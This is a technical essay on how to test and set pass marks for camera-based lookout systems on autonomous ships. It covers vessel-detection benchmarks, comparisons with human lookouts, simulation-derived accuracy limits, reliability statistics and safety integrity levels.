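*Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment* (2025) points out that most vessel datasets consist mainly of daytime pictures in clear weather. WUTDet is an exception. Liang and colleagues collected its 100,576 pictures from ships under way around Zhoushan, China, and published results for five conditions. The table gives average precision in per cent, averaged over the ten IoU thresholds, for the most accurate detector and one that is about twice as fast.

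| Condition | Pictures | DEIM-D-FINE-S | YOLOX-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14,688 | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| Fog | 3,380 | 72.9 | 69.9 |
| Low light | 578 | 72.9 | 69.8 |
| Glare | 900 | 70.7 | 66.6 |
| Rain | 694 | 65.5 | 60.5 |

Rain clearly lowers the scores, and glare lowers them slightly. Liang and colleagues write that all models get worse in fog, but in their own figures every detector scores higher in fog than in normal conditions. A likely reason is that people can label only the ships they can see. Fog hides distant ships, leaving the nearer, easier ones in the test. The foggy pictures average 2.9 labelled ships, compared with 4.0 in normal conditions. The same effect could make glare look less harmful than it is, and the researchers also removed badly blurred pictures.

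The benchmark also excludes pictures without ships, so it cannot measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on empty water. It labels every vessel "ship", on the grounds that type is not critical for avoiding collisions and that small ships are too hard to classify. DNV's two classes of sailing boat reflect the view that type does matter. An assessor could accommodate both views by testing whether the system detects a vessel at long range and whether it classifies the vessel correctly at the shorter range where the planner needs that information.

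Size matters more than weather in these results. The best detector scores 88.4% on large ships but 56.7% on those that cover less than 32 × 32 pixels. Distant objects are hard to detect because they fill few pixels and have blurred outlines, according to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026). New surroundings also lower scores. The same detector's overall score fell from 71.8% to 46.3% when Liang and colleagues tested it on a mixture of WUTDet and two other datasets.

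An assessor should also check the arithmetic in published results. Hyper-YOLO-S, for example, has a reported average precision of 63.1% and an average recall of 29.4%. Liang and colleagues interpret the low recall as severe missed detections. But average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, which ends at the highest recall reached. Since precision is never above 1, average precision cannot exceed that recall, yet here it is more than twice as high. The recall figure is probably a mistake or the result of a different calculation, since similar models have a recall of about 66%.

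Thermal cameras are an obvious aid at night. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on 381 thermal test pictures from German, British and Dutch waters. The winning entry had an average precision of 82.7% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but 48.7% when averaged over the ten thresholds, so it located many objects without outlining them accurately. Small objects were again the main difficulty, and nearly two-thirds of the labelled objects were under 32 × 32 pixels. The winners had also used the unlabelled test pictures in training, which an approval test could not allow. Their combination of six models took about 100 seconds per picture, in which time the ferry and the kayak would come some 400 metres closer together.

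## Setting the pass mark for perception

A tester can count encounters, time each detection and measure position errors, but someone has to decide which results are good enough. Under IMO's rules, the ship should be as safe as a conventional one, which suggests comparing the perception system with a human lookout. Engineers can also set the pass mark by working out how poor the collision avoidance system's input can become before the ship passes too close to others.

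### The equivalence argument

Vasanthan and colleagues call the requirement to be at least as safe as a conventional ship the equivalence principle, and note that Bureau Veritas and Korean Register follow it as well as DNV. Applied to a lookout, the argument has four premises:

1. Conventional ships are safe enough.
2. Someone can measure how well the lookout on a conventional ship performs.
3. The new system does at least as well on the same measure.
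4. Nothing else becomes more dangerous when the system takes over.

If all four are true, a ship with the new system is safe enough too. The argument is attractive because nobody has to say how many collisions are acceptable. The public already tolerates the number that conventional ships have.

Calling conventional ships safe enough is more a political judgement than an engineering finding. It depends on whether a conventional ship is assumed to have a crew that does everything the rules require or one that behaves as real crews do. The British government notice *Use of electronic navigational aids* describes accidents caused primarily by watchkeepers relying on electronic aids instead of keeping a proper visual lookout. A system that only matched real crews could miss as many vessels as they do.

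A study for Denmark's maritime authority used the average human lookout as its standard. The IMO refers instead to the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", which sounds closer to what the rules require than to average human performance. A flag state should choose between these standards before anyone collects data, because the average lookout is probably easier to match.

### Watching the navigator's eyes

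Vasanthan and colleagues warn that a baseline is hard to establish because human behaviour is hard to measure. One reason is that a lookout has to search, since central vision covers only about 5 degrees for each eye, according to *Scanning*, a Seaways article for watchkeepers. The 120 degrees ahead of a ship contain 24 strips of that width, so whether a lookout sees a kayak depends partly on where they happen to be looking.

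The Danish study shows what measuring a lookout involves. Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic Outlook*, compared navigators with cameras on ferries in Danish coastal waters. The researchers came mainly from the Technical University of Denmark and the company FORCE Technology. Navigators wore glasses that recorded where their eyes were pointing, and the researchers took an object as seen when the eyes first rested on it for at least a tenth of a second. Forward-facing cameras recorded the same waters. The researchers later ran a detector on the colour pictures and noted when it first detected and classified each object. They then calculated the difference:

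Δt = time of the navigator's first fixation − time of the detector's first detection

A positive value means the detector was earlier. Its lead averaged 23.9 seconds, in which time a ferry at 12 knots covers about 150 metres. The average was 30 seconds for ships and 11 seconds for buoys.

The system was faster on average, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 seconds. If they follow the normal distribution that the researchers fitted to them, the navigator was first for about 28% of objects.

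The study also cannot show whether people or cameras miss more objects. Time differences exist only for objects that both found, so objects that either one missed do not affect the average. The researchers tested the detector's misses separately, on 111 pictures. It found all 47 nearby buoys and all 83 nearby ships, but only 27 of 82 distant buoys. For distant ships, the published table lists no misses, but the text gives a detection rate of about 66%. The detector also reported 34 ships and 6 buoys that were not there, often because it mistook clouds or distant land for ships. Nobody counted how many distant buoys the navigators missed, so the detector's result cannot be compared with theirs.

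Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Outlook for Navigation*, a conference paper on the same study, that the detector eventually finds distant objects as they come closer. That is a fair defence if the detector finds them early enough for the ship to avoid them, which depends on the speed of both vessels.

A fixation is also an imperfect sign that someone has noticed an object. A navigator may notice a ferry on radar, or out of the corner of an eye, and look straight at it only later, so the glasses would record a late detection. They also could not show which objects on the radar or chart display the navigator was looking at. On one crossing from Elsinore, the navigator kept watching a headland with no ship in sight because he knew that large, fast ships could come out from behind it. Δt does not measure this kind of good lookout practice.

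The glasses worked only in daylight, so the study has no results for navigators in the dark. Cameras may have their greatest advantage then, since the researchers found that a thermal camera showed objects equally well by day and night. The study also doesn't state how many navigators took part, so readers can't tell how much the average depends on one or two people.

### Using an eyesight test as the baseline

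One way to avoid these difficulties is to use the eyesight that the rules require instead of observing people at work. Tervo and Lehtovaara, in *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety*, propose this on behalf of ABB, a supplier of ship automation. They put the minimum eyesight for deck officers, under the international convention on seafarers' training, at 2 arcminutes, or one-thirtieth of a degree. An object of height h fills that angle at a distance of

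d = h / tan(2 arcminutes) ≈ 1,719 × h

so a boat 1 metre high should be visible at about 1.7 kilometres. Tervo and Lehtovaara would accept a camera as equal to a person at detection if it could detect targets of this apparent size above the horizon, in front of it, and in reduced visibility.

This number assumes that the person is already looking at the boat. In Tervo and Lehtovaara's table, the distance of 1.7 kilometres applies when the boat is within 2 degrees of the centre of vision, and it falls to 100 metres when the boat is 30 degrees to the side. The camera detects the same boat at 3.8 kilometres, but at full zoom its view is only 2.3 degrees wide, so it would have to point in 53 directions to cover 120 degrees. The comparison therefore leaves out the search, which is much of a lookout's work.

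ABB's trial near Helsinki was also easy, because the camera was on a stationary vessel in clear weather rather than on a moving ship in spray. The camera could detect a pleasure craft 6.8 kilometres away, a kilometre farther than expected. As a supplier, ABB has an obvious interest in the result.

### Borrowing figures from radar

*Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements* (Jokela and Kauvo, 2023) states that there is no established method for setting requirements for an electronic lookout. Jokela and Kauvo, of the Finnish research centre VTT, started from a proposal by ABB, a partner in the project. Most of their detection figures come from IMO's performance standard for radar. The table compares some of their required distances with the distance at which the object spans 2 arcminutes, ignoring the curve of the Earth.

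| Object | Height | Distance at 2 arcminutes | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel 10 metres long | 2 m | 3.4 km | 6.3 km |
| Small vessel with radar reflector | 4 m | 6.9 km | 9.3 km |
| Ship over 500 gross tonnage | 5 m | 8.6 km | 14.8 km |
| Ship over 5,000 gross tonnage | 10 m | 17.2 km | 20.4 km |

The radar figures are stricter than the eyesight minimum in every row. A camera could fall short of the radar figures and still see as far as a person with the minimum permitted eyesight, so these figures do not follow from the equivalence principle.

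The minimum camera resolution is also too low for the required detection distances. Jokela and Kauvo ask for at least 70 pixels per degree. At that resolution, the 10-metre vessel would be about 1 pixel high at 6.3 kilometres. The smallest detection they describe from their own tests was 7 by 11 pixels, so a supplier could meet the minimum and have almost no chance of detecting the vessel at the required distance.

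The detection rate must be at least 80%, because the radar standard requires the target to be indicated in at least eight scans out of ten. Jokela and Kauvo apply this rate to each object separately, so a system that completely missed one kayak in ten would fail, as it should. But a system could fail to detect a kayak for two minutes of a ten-minute approach and still pass, even if those were the last two minutes. The list has no limit on false alarms.

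In their field tests, Jokela and Kauvo filmed passing ships from a pilot station near Helsinki. Their detector found one large ferry at about 19 kilometres and another at 20. This is not enough evidence for their conclusion that present technology can meet the detection requirements in the permitted conditions (open sea, clear weather, good light and winds up to Beaufort force 3). Both distances are slightly short of the required 20.4 kilometres, two ferries cannot establish an 80% detection rate, and large ferries are much easier to see than small boats.

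### When other ships misread a manoeuvre

A system that detects everything a person detects could still make the sea more dangerous. IMO's resolution adopting the new Code mentions a particular need for guidance when autonomous ships are "operating jointly with conventional ships". Vasanthan and colleagues warn that an autonomous ship may respond differently to a vessel on a collision course, which could confuse the people on other ships. They consider the effect on overall risk unclear.

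Suppose two ships are crossing, and COLREG requires the autonomous one to give way. An officer would normally make one large, early turn that the other ship can see. The autonomous ship's perception system detects the other ship correctly, but its software calculates that several small turns will be enough. The officer on the other ship sees the autonomous ship but no clear change in its course, concludes that it has not noticed them, and turns too. The two manoeuvres may then cancel each other out.

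This concern is plausible, but Vasanthan and colleagues give no accident figures for it. Comparing lookouts cannot settle it because the danger arises from what the ship does with the information. Testing it also requires the collision avoidance system and, preferably, experienced officers on the other ships.

A human lookout also watches for things that a boat detector may not detect. The international standards quoted by Jokela and Kauvo require a lookout to detect ships and aircraft in distress, shipwrecked people, wrecks and debris. A detector with only two classes, ship and buoy, like the one in the Danish study, could match a navigator on both but have no class for a person in the water. It could then be part of a system equivalent to a human lookout only if someone or something else did the rest of the job.

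### Working back from collision avoidance

The ferry contracts described earlier leave the required accuracy of obstacle data blank. Løvoll and colleagues simulated how position errors affect the closest distance between two ships, and their simulations could be used to find the figure without measuring how well a human lookout performs.

Their simulator is a closed loop, which means that the result of each step becomes the input to the next:

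1. A scenario sets the ships' starting positions, speeds and planned routes.
2. A simple model of the perception system takes the other ship's true position, speed and heading, and adds random error to the measurements.
3. A tracker smooths the noisy measurements and can predict the other ship's movement if it briefly disappears.
4. The collision avoidance system, a simplified version of a published algorithm, chooses a course.
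5. A controller steers a simulated ferry along that course, and the ferry's new position goes back into step 2.

The loop matters because an error can make the ship turn, which changes what happens next. Replaying recorded sensor data would not show this, because the ship's course in the recording is fixed.

The position errors followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. With a standard deviation of 8 metres, about two-thirds of the errors along any one direction are smaller than 8 metres, and about one in twenty is larger than 16. A single run could go well or badly by chance, so averaging 1,000 runs at each noise level gives a more reliable result. If the closest distance varied between runs with a standard deviation of 50 metres, for example, the average of 1,000 runs would be accurate to within about 3 metres.

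Besides measuring the closest distance, Løvoll and colleagues counted course changes of more than 10 degrees. The count is a rough check of compliance with COLREG, which favours a few clear manoeuvres over many small ones.

| Result | Crossing | Head-on |
|---|---|---|
| Average closest distance without noise | 358 m | 374 m |
| Average closest distance with noise | about 330 m at 8 m or more | about 365 m above 15 m |
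| Distance lost | about 28 m (7.8%) | about 9 m (2.4%) |
| Course changes without noise | about 7 | about 3 |

In the crossing, even small errors had some effect. In the head-on meeting, the distance began to fall noticeably only at about 5 metres of noise. Course changes also became more frequent as the noise grew, especially in the crossing. Løvoll and colleagues think the high number of course changes in the crossing without noise probably reflects a weakness in the algorithm they chose.

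### From the curve to a requirement

Løvoll and colleagues do not set a pass mark, but anyone who decides how much distance the ship may lose can work one out from their results. Suppose a flag state allows noise to reduce the average closest distance by at most 5%. That distance must then be at least 0.95 × 358 = 340 metres in the crossing and 0.95 × 374 = 355 metres in the head-on meeting. With 8 metres of noise, the distance in the crossing falls to about 330 metres, so the ship fails. In the head-on meeting, the distance is still about 365 metres when the noise is above 15 metres, so the ship passes.

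A ship that must handle both the crossing and the head-on meeting needs a perception system with position noise below 8 metres, even though the head-on meeting alone would allow much more. If the loss grew in proportion to the noise, it would reach 5% at about 5 metres. The relationship may not be proportional, so an engineer should run more simulations between 0 and 8 metres before writing a number into a contract.

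Setting a separate limit for each kind of encounter would be risky because the ship relies on the perception system to identify the encounter, and a small error in the other vessel's estimated course can make a crossing look like a head-on meeting. Adding more scenarios can only tighten the requirement or leave it unchanged. If the ship could tolerate only 3 metres of noise when overtaking, the limit for the whole system would be 3 metres.

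Counting course changes may lead to a stricter noise limit than measuring distance does. In the head-on meeting, the average number of course changes began to rise when the noise exceeded 9 metres. If the flag state allowed no increase, the head-on meeting would fail above 9 metres, even though it passes on distance. Course changes caused by poor perception could also confuse other ships, because an officer watching the simulated ferry would see it repeatedly switch direction.

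The choice of 5% strongly affects the result. If the flag state allowed a 10% loss, the ships in the crossing would need to stay only 322 metres apart, and the crossing would pass the test with 8 metres of noise. The method still requires judgement, but it replaces a question about sensor accuracy, which few people could answer directly, with one about how close ships may pass, which experienced officers can discuss.

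A percentage pass mark also makes sense only if the distance without noise was safe. That distance depends on the algorithm's settings, and losing 5% of 358 metres is very different from losing 5% of 30 metres. A fixed minimum distance for each vessel type and speed would be easier to defend.

### What position noise leaves out

Løvoll and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few traffic situations and ship types, and left out wind, waves, currents and shallows. They call both of their safety measures simplistic and do not base the errors on data from real sensors. The results also depend on the collision avoidance settings. For example, more frequent updates make the ship react more to noise, while a better tracker reduces the effect of that noise. A pass mark found this way therefore applies only to one pairing of perception and collision avoidance systems, and engineers would have to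 derive it again if a change to either system's software affected the result.

Random noise is also a fairly mild kind of error, because averaging reduces it. If a tracker averages 25 independent measurements with 8 metres of noise, the error of the average is 8/√25 = 1.6 metres. Averaging does not reduce a constant error, such as that of a badly aligned camera that places every object 8 metres too far to the left. The simulator can add constant errors, but the published results cover only random noise. A contract that allowed "8 metres of error" without saying which kind could accept a much worse system than the ones simulated.

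The most serious omission is missed detections. Gaussian noise puts the other ship in slightly the wrong place, but the collision avoidance system always receives a position for it, so the noise cannot represent a kayak that goes undetected.

An average distance could even hide such cases. Suppose the other ship is missing from the data in 50 of 1,000 crossings and a collision follows each time, while the ships pass 358 metres apart in the other 950. The average is 0.95 × 358 = 340 metres, which just meets the 5% limit. A usable criterion would limit the share of runs in which the ships come closer than a stated distance.

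Engineers could use the simulator to find how late the system can detect an object. They would delay the first report a little more in each set of runs until the ship no longer keeps its minimum distance. That would give a required detection range, like the 70 metres from the ferry's braking calculation. It would not give an acceptable rate for complete misses, because a ship that receives no report holds its course, and whether it collides depends on where the two vessels were heading.

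The acceptable miss rate has to come from the number of collisions people will accept. Suppose a ferry meets 200 kayaks a year that it would hit if neither took evasive action, and the kayaker gets out of the way nine times out of ten. If the ferry's system misses one kayak in 100, the expected number of collisions is 200 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. To reduce that to one every hundred years, the system may miss only one kayak in 2,000, and a trial with a few hundred kayaks could not show that it meets that limit.

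## How much testing a reliability figure needs

A limit of one missed kayak in 2,000 is a claim about reliability, the probability that a system performs its function without failure over a stated use or period. If a ferry's perception system encounters 1,500 kayaks in a season and reports three of them too late, its observed reliability is 99.8% per encounter. Reliability differs from accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on a test. A detector that is right on 990 of 1,000 test pictures has an accuracy of 99%, wherever it is later used. Reliability also differs from safety, which concerns harm. If the 70-metre detection range is based on an empty ferry, and a full one needs 90 metres, the system can report every kayak at 70 metres and the ferry can still hit one.

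### Encounters without a miss

Suppose a system misses each kayak with probability p, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that it detects all of n kayaks is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a run without misses would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

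| Encounters without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

The 95% means that a system with a miss rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. It is not the probability that the claim is true.

A supplier that wants to claim one miss in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. At ten a day, that takes about eight years. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that all the tests must use the same version of the software, so the supplier could not retrain its detector in that time. If the system misses one kayak along the way, the tester needs the n at which the chance of no more than one miss is 5%, which is about 47,000 encounters, or 13 years.

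A system that meets its claimed reliability can still fail the test. If it misses one kayak in 10,000 on average, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. At one miss in 100,000, the chance rises to 74%, so a supplier needs a system about ten times better than its claim to be fairly confident of passing.

The supplier and surveyor should also agree beforehand what happens after a miss. Suppose they plan 30,000 encounters, the system misses one kayak, and the supplier asks to continue to 47,000. Allowing this extension raises the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes from 5% to about 7.6%.

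### Why pictures cannot stand in for encounters

Counting pictures instead of encounters could shorten a supplier's eight-year trial, but it would overstate the detector's reliability. If the detector misses none of 25 kayaks, each met in a separate encounter, the result supports a limit of only 11% on the miss rate. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 1,200 in a two-minute encounter, so the same trial yields 30,000 pictures. If the detector finds the kayak in every picture, applying the formula to pictures would seem to support a limit of one miss in 10,000.

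The difference comes from the correlation between pictures of the same kayak. With a correlation of 0, the result on one picture is no guide to the result on another. With a correlation of 1, the detector finds the kayak in all of them or in none. If ρ is the correlation between any two pictures in an encounter, the number of independent pictures that would carry the same information is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

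For 1,200 pictures and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,200/600.5, or about two. A faster camera would not help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 pictures count as only about ten.

A supplier whose system missed nothing in the test pictures cannot use them to show that the correlation between misses is low, because estimating that correlation requires some misses. Counting encounters instead of pictures avoids this problem, although encounters can be related too. For example, ten hired kayaks of the same make, passing in the same evening light, share much of what determines whether the system detects them.

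### How often each condition occurs

A miss rate also depends on where and when the ship sails. The operational profile describes how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose a ferry meets 95% of its kayaks in clear weather, when the system misses 0.1%, and 5% in fog, when it misses 5%. The overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%

Fog accounts for only one encounter in 20 but nearly three-quarters of the misses. If the same system moves to a route with twice as much fog, the rate becomes

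0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%

The miss rate has risen by 71% although nobody has changed the software.

The shares must refer to encounters, not hours. People paddle less in fog, so the ferry might spend 5% of its hours in fog but meet only 1% of its kayaks then. The overall miss rate would then be about 0.15%.

A trial that follows the natural mix of weather is slow to reveal a problem with fog. About 15 of 300 encounters would take place in fog, and a system that misses 5% of kayaks in fog has a 46% chance of detecting all 15. The tester can learn more by arranging several hundred encounters in fog and then weighting the results by how common fog is on the route.

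### Dividing the inputs into thousands of cells

Light, distance, hull colour and waves matter as well as fog, and two conditions cannot represent them all. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same weighted sum to thousands of small groups of inputs, which they call cells. They want to know the probability that a model misclassifies the next input it receives in use:

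λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the share of real inputs that fall in cell i, and λᵢ is the model's error rate in that cell. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same right answer. The smallest distance between two labelled examples of different classes indicates how small the cells must be.
2. Estimate how often real inputs fall in each cell, by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
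3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the model's errors. A labelled example provides the right answer for its whole cell. In a cell without one, the model's own majority answer counts as right. A cell with conflicting labels gets an error rate of 100%.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use, add the results, and combine the uncertainties into an upper limit.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a task set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes. They divide the square into 62,500 cells. The average error rate per cell is 0.30%, but the weighted estimate is 0.49%, because the model makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where points are common.

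The model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, nearly four times the weighted estimate, but the two figures should be similar if the test points came from the same distribution as real inputs. A likely reason for the gap is the third step, which counts a model that is consistently wrong in an empty cell as always right there. The published upper limit, 0.490%, is also suspiciously close to the estimate. The paper's formula gives 0.88% with the variance listed beside that limit, so the variance column probably contains standard deviations.

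The paper's marine example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a wave tank and then docks. It has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. Dong and colleagues began by identifying hazards, such as the detector giving the path planner the wrong class for an object, which could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. They then used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to connect the detector's error rate to such events. To set an acceptable accident rate, they suggest comparing the vehicle with human divers or remote operators, but say data on human performance may be lacking.

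Each picture consists of 196,608 numbers, too many to divide the possible pictures into cells and test every cell. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each picture into eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and tested the detector on small variations of randomly chosen pictures. A detector trained on deliberately altered pictures had a lower estimated error rate than an ordinary one. The same training may have made the detector worse on a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, where mean average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81.

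Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the collected data represent real use, although developers often balance their training data so that rare classes appear more often. The method also assumes that inputs within a cell are equally likely and that the estimates for different cells are independent, though they admit that independence is hard to justify. The model covers only classification, and they leave detection timing, localisation and tracking for later work.

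For a ship's lookout, the most important limit is that the method does not cover objects the detector never reports, such as a missed kayak. In the underwater case, the researchers also removed pictures with more than one kind of object, which would be most of the pictures a camera takes in a busy harbour. An assessor could still use the weighted sum by replacing pictures with encounters and cells with a few dozen conditions.

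### Test mileage on roads and at sea

The same calculation applies to autonomous cars, but with much rarer events. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

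Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. A 5% difference would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". They recommend adding other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and designing regulations that can change as evidence comes in.

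The amount of testing needed depends on the confidence level and on what counts as a failure. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, a claim of one missed kayak in 10,000 needs only about 6,900 encounters without a miss instead of 30,000, so a reliability figure means little without its confidence level.

Counting crashes instead of deaths reduces the required mileage much more. In the mailing-list reply *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes may be the better measure because seat belts and air bags will still prevent many of them from becoming fatal. He estimated that about 1 million miles would be needed, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions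 as human drivers. A million miles on dry motorways would therefore not be enough.

Counting missed kayaks instead of collisions helps a ferry in the same way. To show directly that it has no more than one collision in a hundred years, a ferry would have to sail for about 300 years without a collision. Showing that it meets its limit of one miss in 2,000 takes 6,000 encounters without a miss, or less than two years at ten encounters a day. But the shorter test shows that collisions are rare enough only if the assumptions connecting misses to collisions are right, such as the assumption that the kayaker gets out of the way nine times out of ten.

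A hundred cars of the same model all provide evidence about one system, but ships are often built individually. Løvoll and colleagues write that few ships have autonomous navigation systems, and that their hardware and operational design domains vary greatly. If ten ferries had the same equipment and similar routes, and each met ten kayaks a day, they would reach 30,000 encounters between them in ten months. If the ferries had different cameras, mounting heights and waters, each would need eight years to reach that number on its own, unless an engineer could justify pooling the results. Løvoll and colleagues see a combination of modular systems, real-life testing and extensive simulation as the only viable path.

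### Counting what engineers knew before the trial

The failure-free formula gives the same result for a carefully developed system and a careless prototype if both pass the same trial. Bayesian statistics accounts for the difference through a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the trial and is then updated with the results. A 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends this approach as more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence in its safety.

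The post's author had worked on a reply to Kalra and Paddock, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Few engineers could justify a probability for every possible failure rate, so the method asks for much less. The engineer states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, which is stricter than the claim p. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. After n trials without failure, the confidence that the system meets the claim is at least

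θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose engineers are 90% confident before road testing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. They then need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they start with 10% confidence, they need 476 million.

The same formula works for kayaks. In the table, the claim is one miss in 10,000 and the goal is one in a million.

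| Confidence in the goal before the trial | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | None |

The main objection is that the conclusion can rest on the prior rather than on the trial, as the last row shows. Someone who is already 95% confident that the system meets the stricter goal doesn't need a trial. The row above it has a milder form of the same problem. To save 22,500 encounters, the supplier must justify 90% confidence in a miss rate a hundred times lower than the one it wants to prove.

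Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the record of similar systems, on simulation, and on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Boat detectors are too new to have much of a record, and radar, the obvious simpler backup, gets only a weak echo from a kayak, so a surveyor should probably not accept a 90% prior for kayaks today. The method is still useful because the supplier has to state how much of its confidence comes from the trial and how much from elsewhere. Even according to the mailing-list post, strong claims remain hard to prove and the result depends heavily on the prior.

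Two features of the method limit how optimistic a generous prior can make the result. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, and a failure greatly increases the testing required. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

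The method can also use evidence from a different ship. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and then moves to another. If engineers are certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, another 170 million, more than twice the original test. A small doubt about whether two ferry routes are alike could also add a lot of testing.

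All these calculations, and Dong and colleagues' model, treat trials as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) drop that assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor also suspects that successive results may be positively correlated, confidence rises at first as tests without failures accumulate, but eventually falls.

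A very long run of tests without a failure has more than one possible explanation. The system may be reliable, the tests may all have been easy, or the test oracle (the person or program that decides whether a test was passed) may be faulty. A few isolated failures can allow confidence to keep growing, because they are evidence against the idea that every result repeats the last. However, each failure also greatly increases the amount of testing required.

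On a ferry, the test oracle might be an officer. In glare, an officer or a labeller can overlook the same kayaks as the camera. Before trusting thousands of encounters with no recorded errors, a surveyor could send kayaks carrying satellite trackers past the ferry, without telling the officer when, and check whether the trial's records include every kayak the system missed.

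## Safety integrity levels and machine learning outside shipping

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for oil platforms also need failure rates too low to prove by trials alone. Most follow IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic equipment and its software working correctly. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, for example by closing a valve when pressure gets too high. The standard gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

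### A failure rate joined to a way of working

Each safety integrity level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The limit is set per demand if the plant needs the function no more than once a year, and per hour if it needs the function more often or continuously.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
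| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The level also determines how strictly the supplier must specify, write and test the software. Engineers calculate a failure rate for the hardware, because parts fail at random, but not for the software. *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a DNV study for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, attributes this to the standards' strict development requirements, which lead engineers to treat dangerous software failures as negligible next to hardware failures. The study acknowledges that this simplification is open to criticism and that industries use it for lack of a better method.

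The hourly limits are hard for a lookout system to meet. Suppose the ferry in the earlier example sails 4,000 hours a year and in that time meets 200 kayaks that it would hit if neither took evasive action. Its limit of one miss in 2,000 allows 0.1 misses a year, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The system could miss only one kayak in 5,000 to reach SIL 1, and only one in 50,000 to reach SIL 2. Demonstrating the SIL 2 rate with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 encounters without a miss.

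A supplier could still buy a computer with a SIL 2 certificate and run its detector on it. The certificate would mean that the computer rarely fails dangerously, but it would not be evidence that the detector finds kayaks.

### Why a trained model does not fit

The development rules assume that someone has written down what the software must do. ISO and IEC addressed the problem in a technical report, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

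An assessor of ordinary software can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. A machine-learning detector is trained on images rather than written to a specification, so the assessor has no separate requirement to trace for detecting kayaks in glare.

Code coverage measures, which show how much of a program the tests run, also lose their value for neural networks. In ordinary software, the structure of the program roughly follows the structure of the problem, so a rule about sailing boats has its own branch, and a tester can check that some test reaches it. A neural network performs nearly the same multiplications on every picture, so a supplier could truthfully report 100% code coverage after testing it on one picture of empty water.

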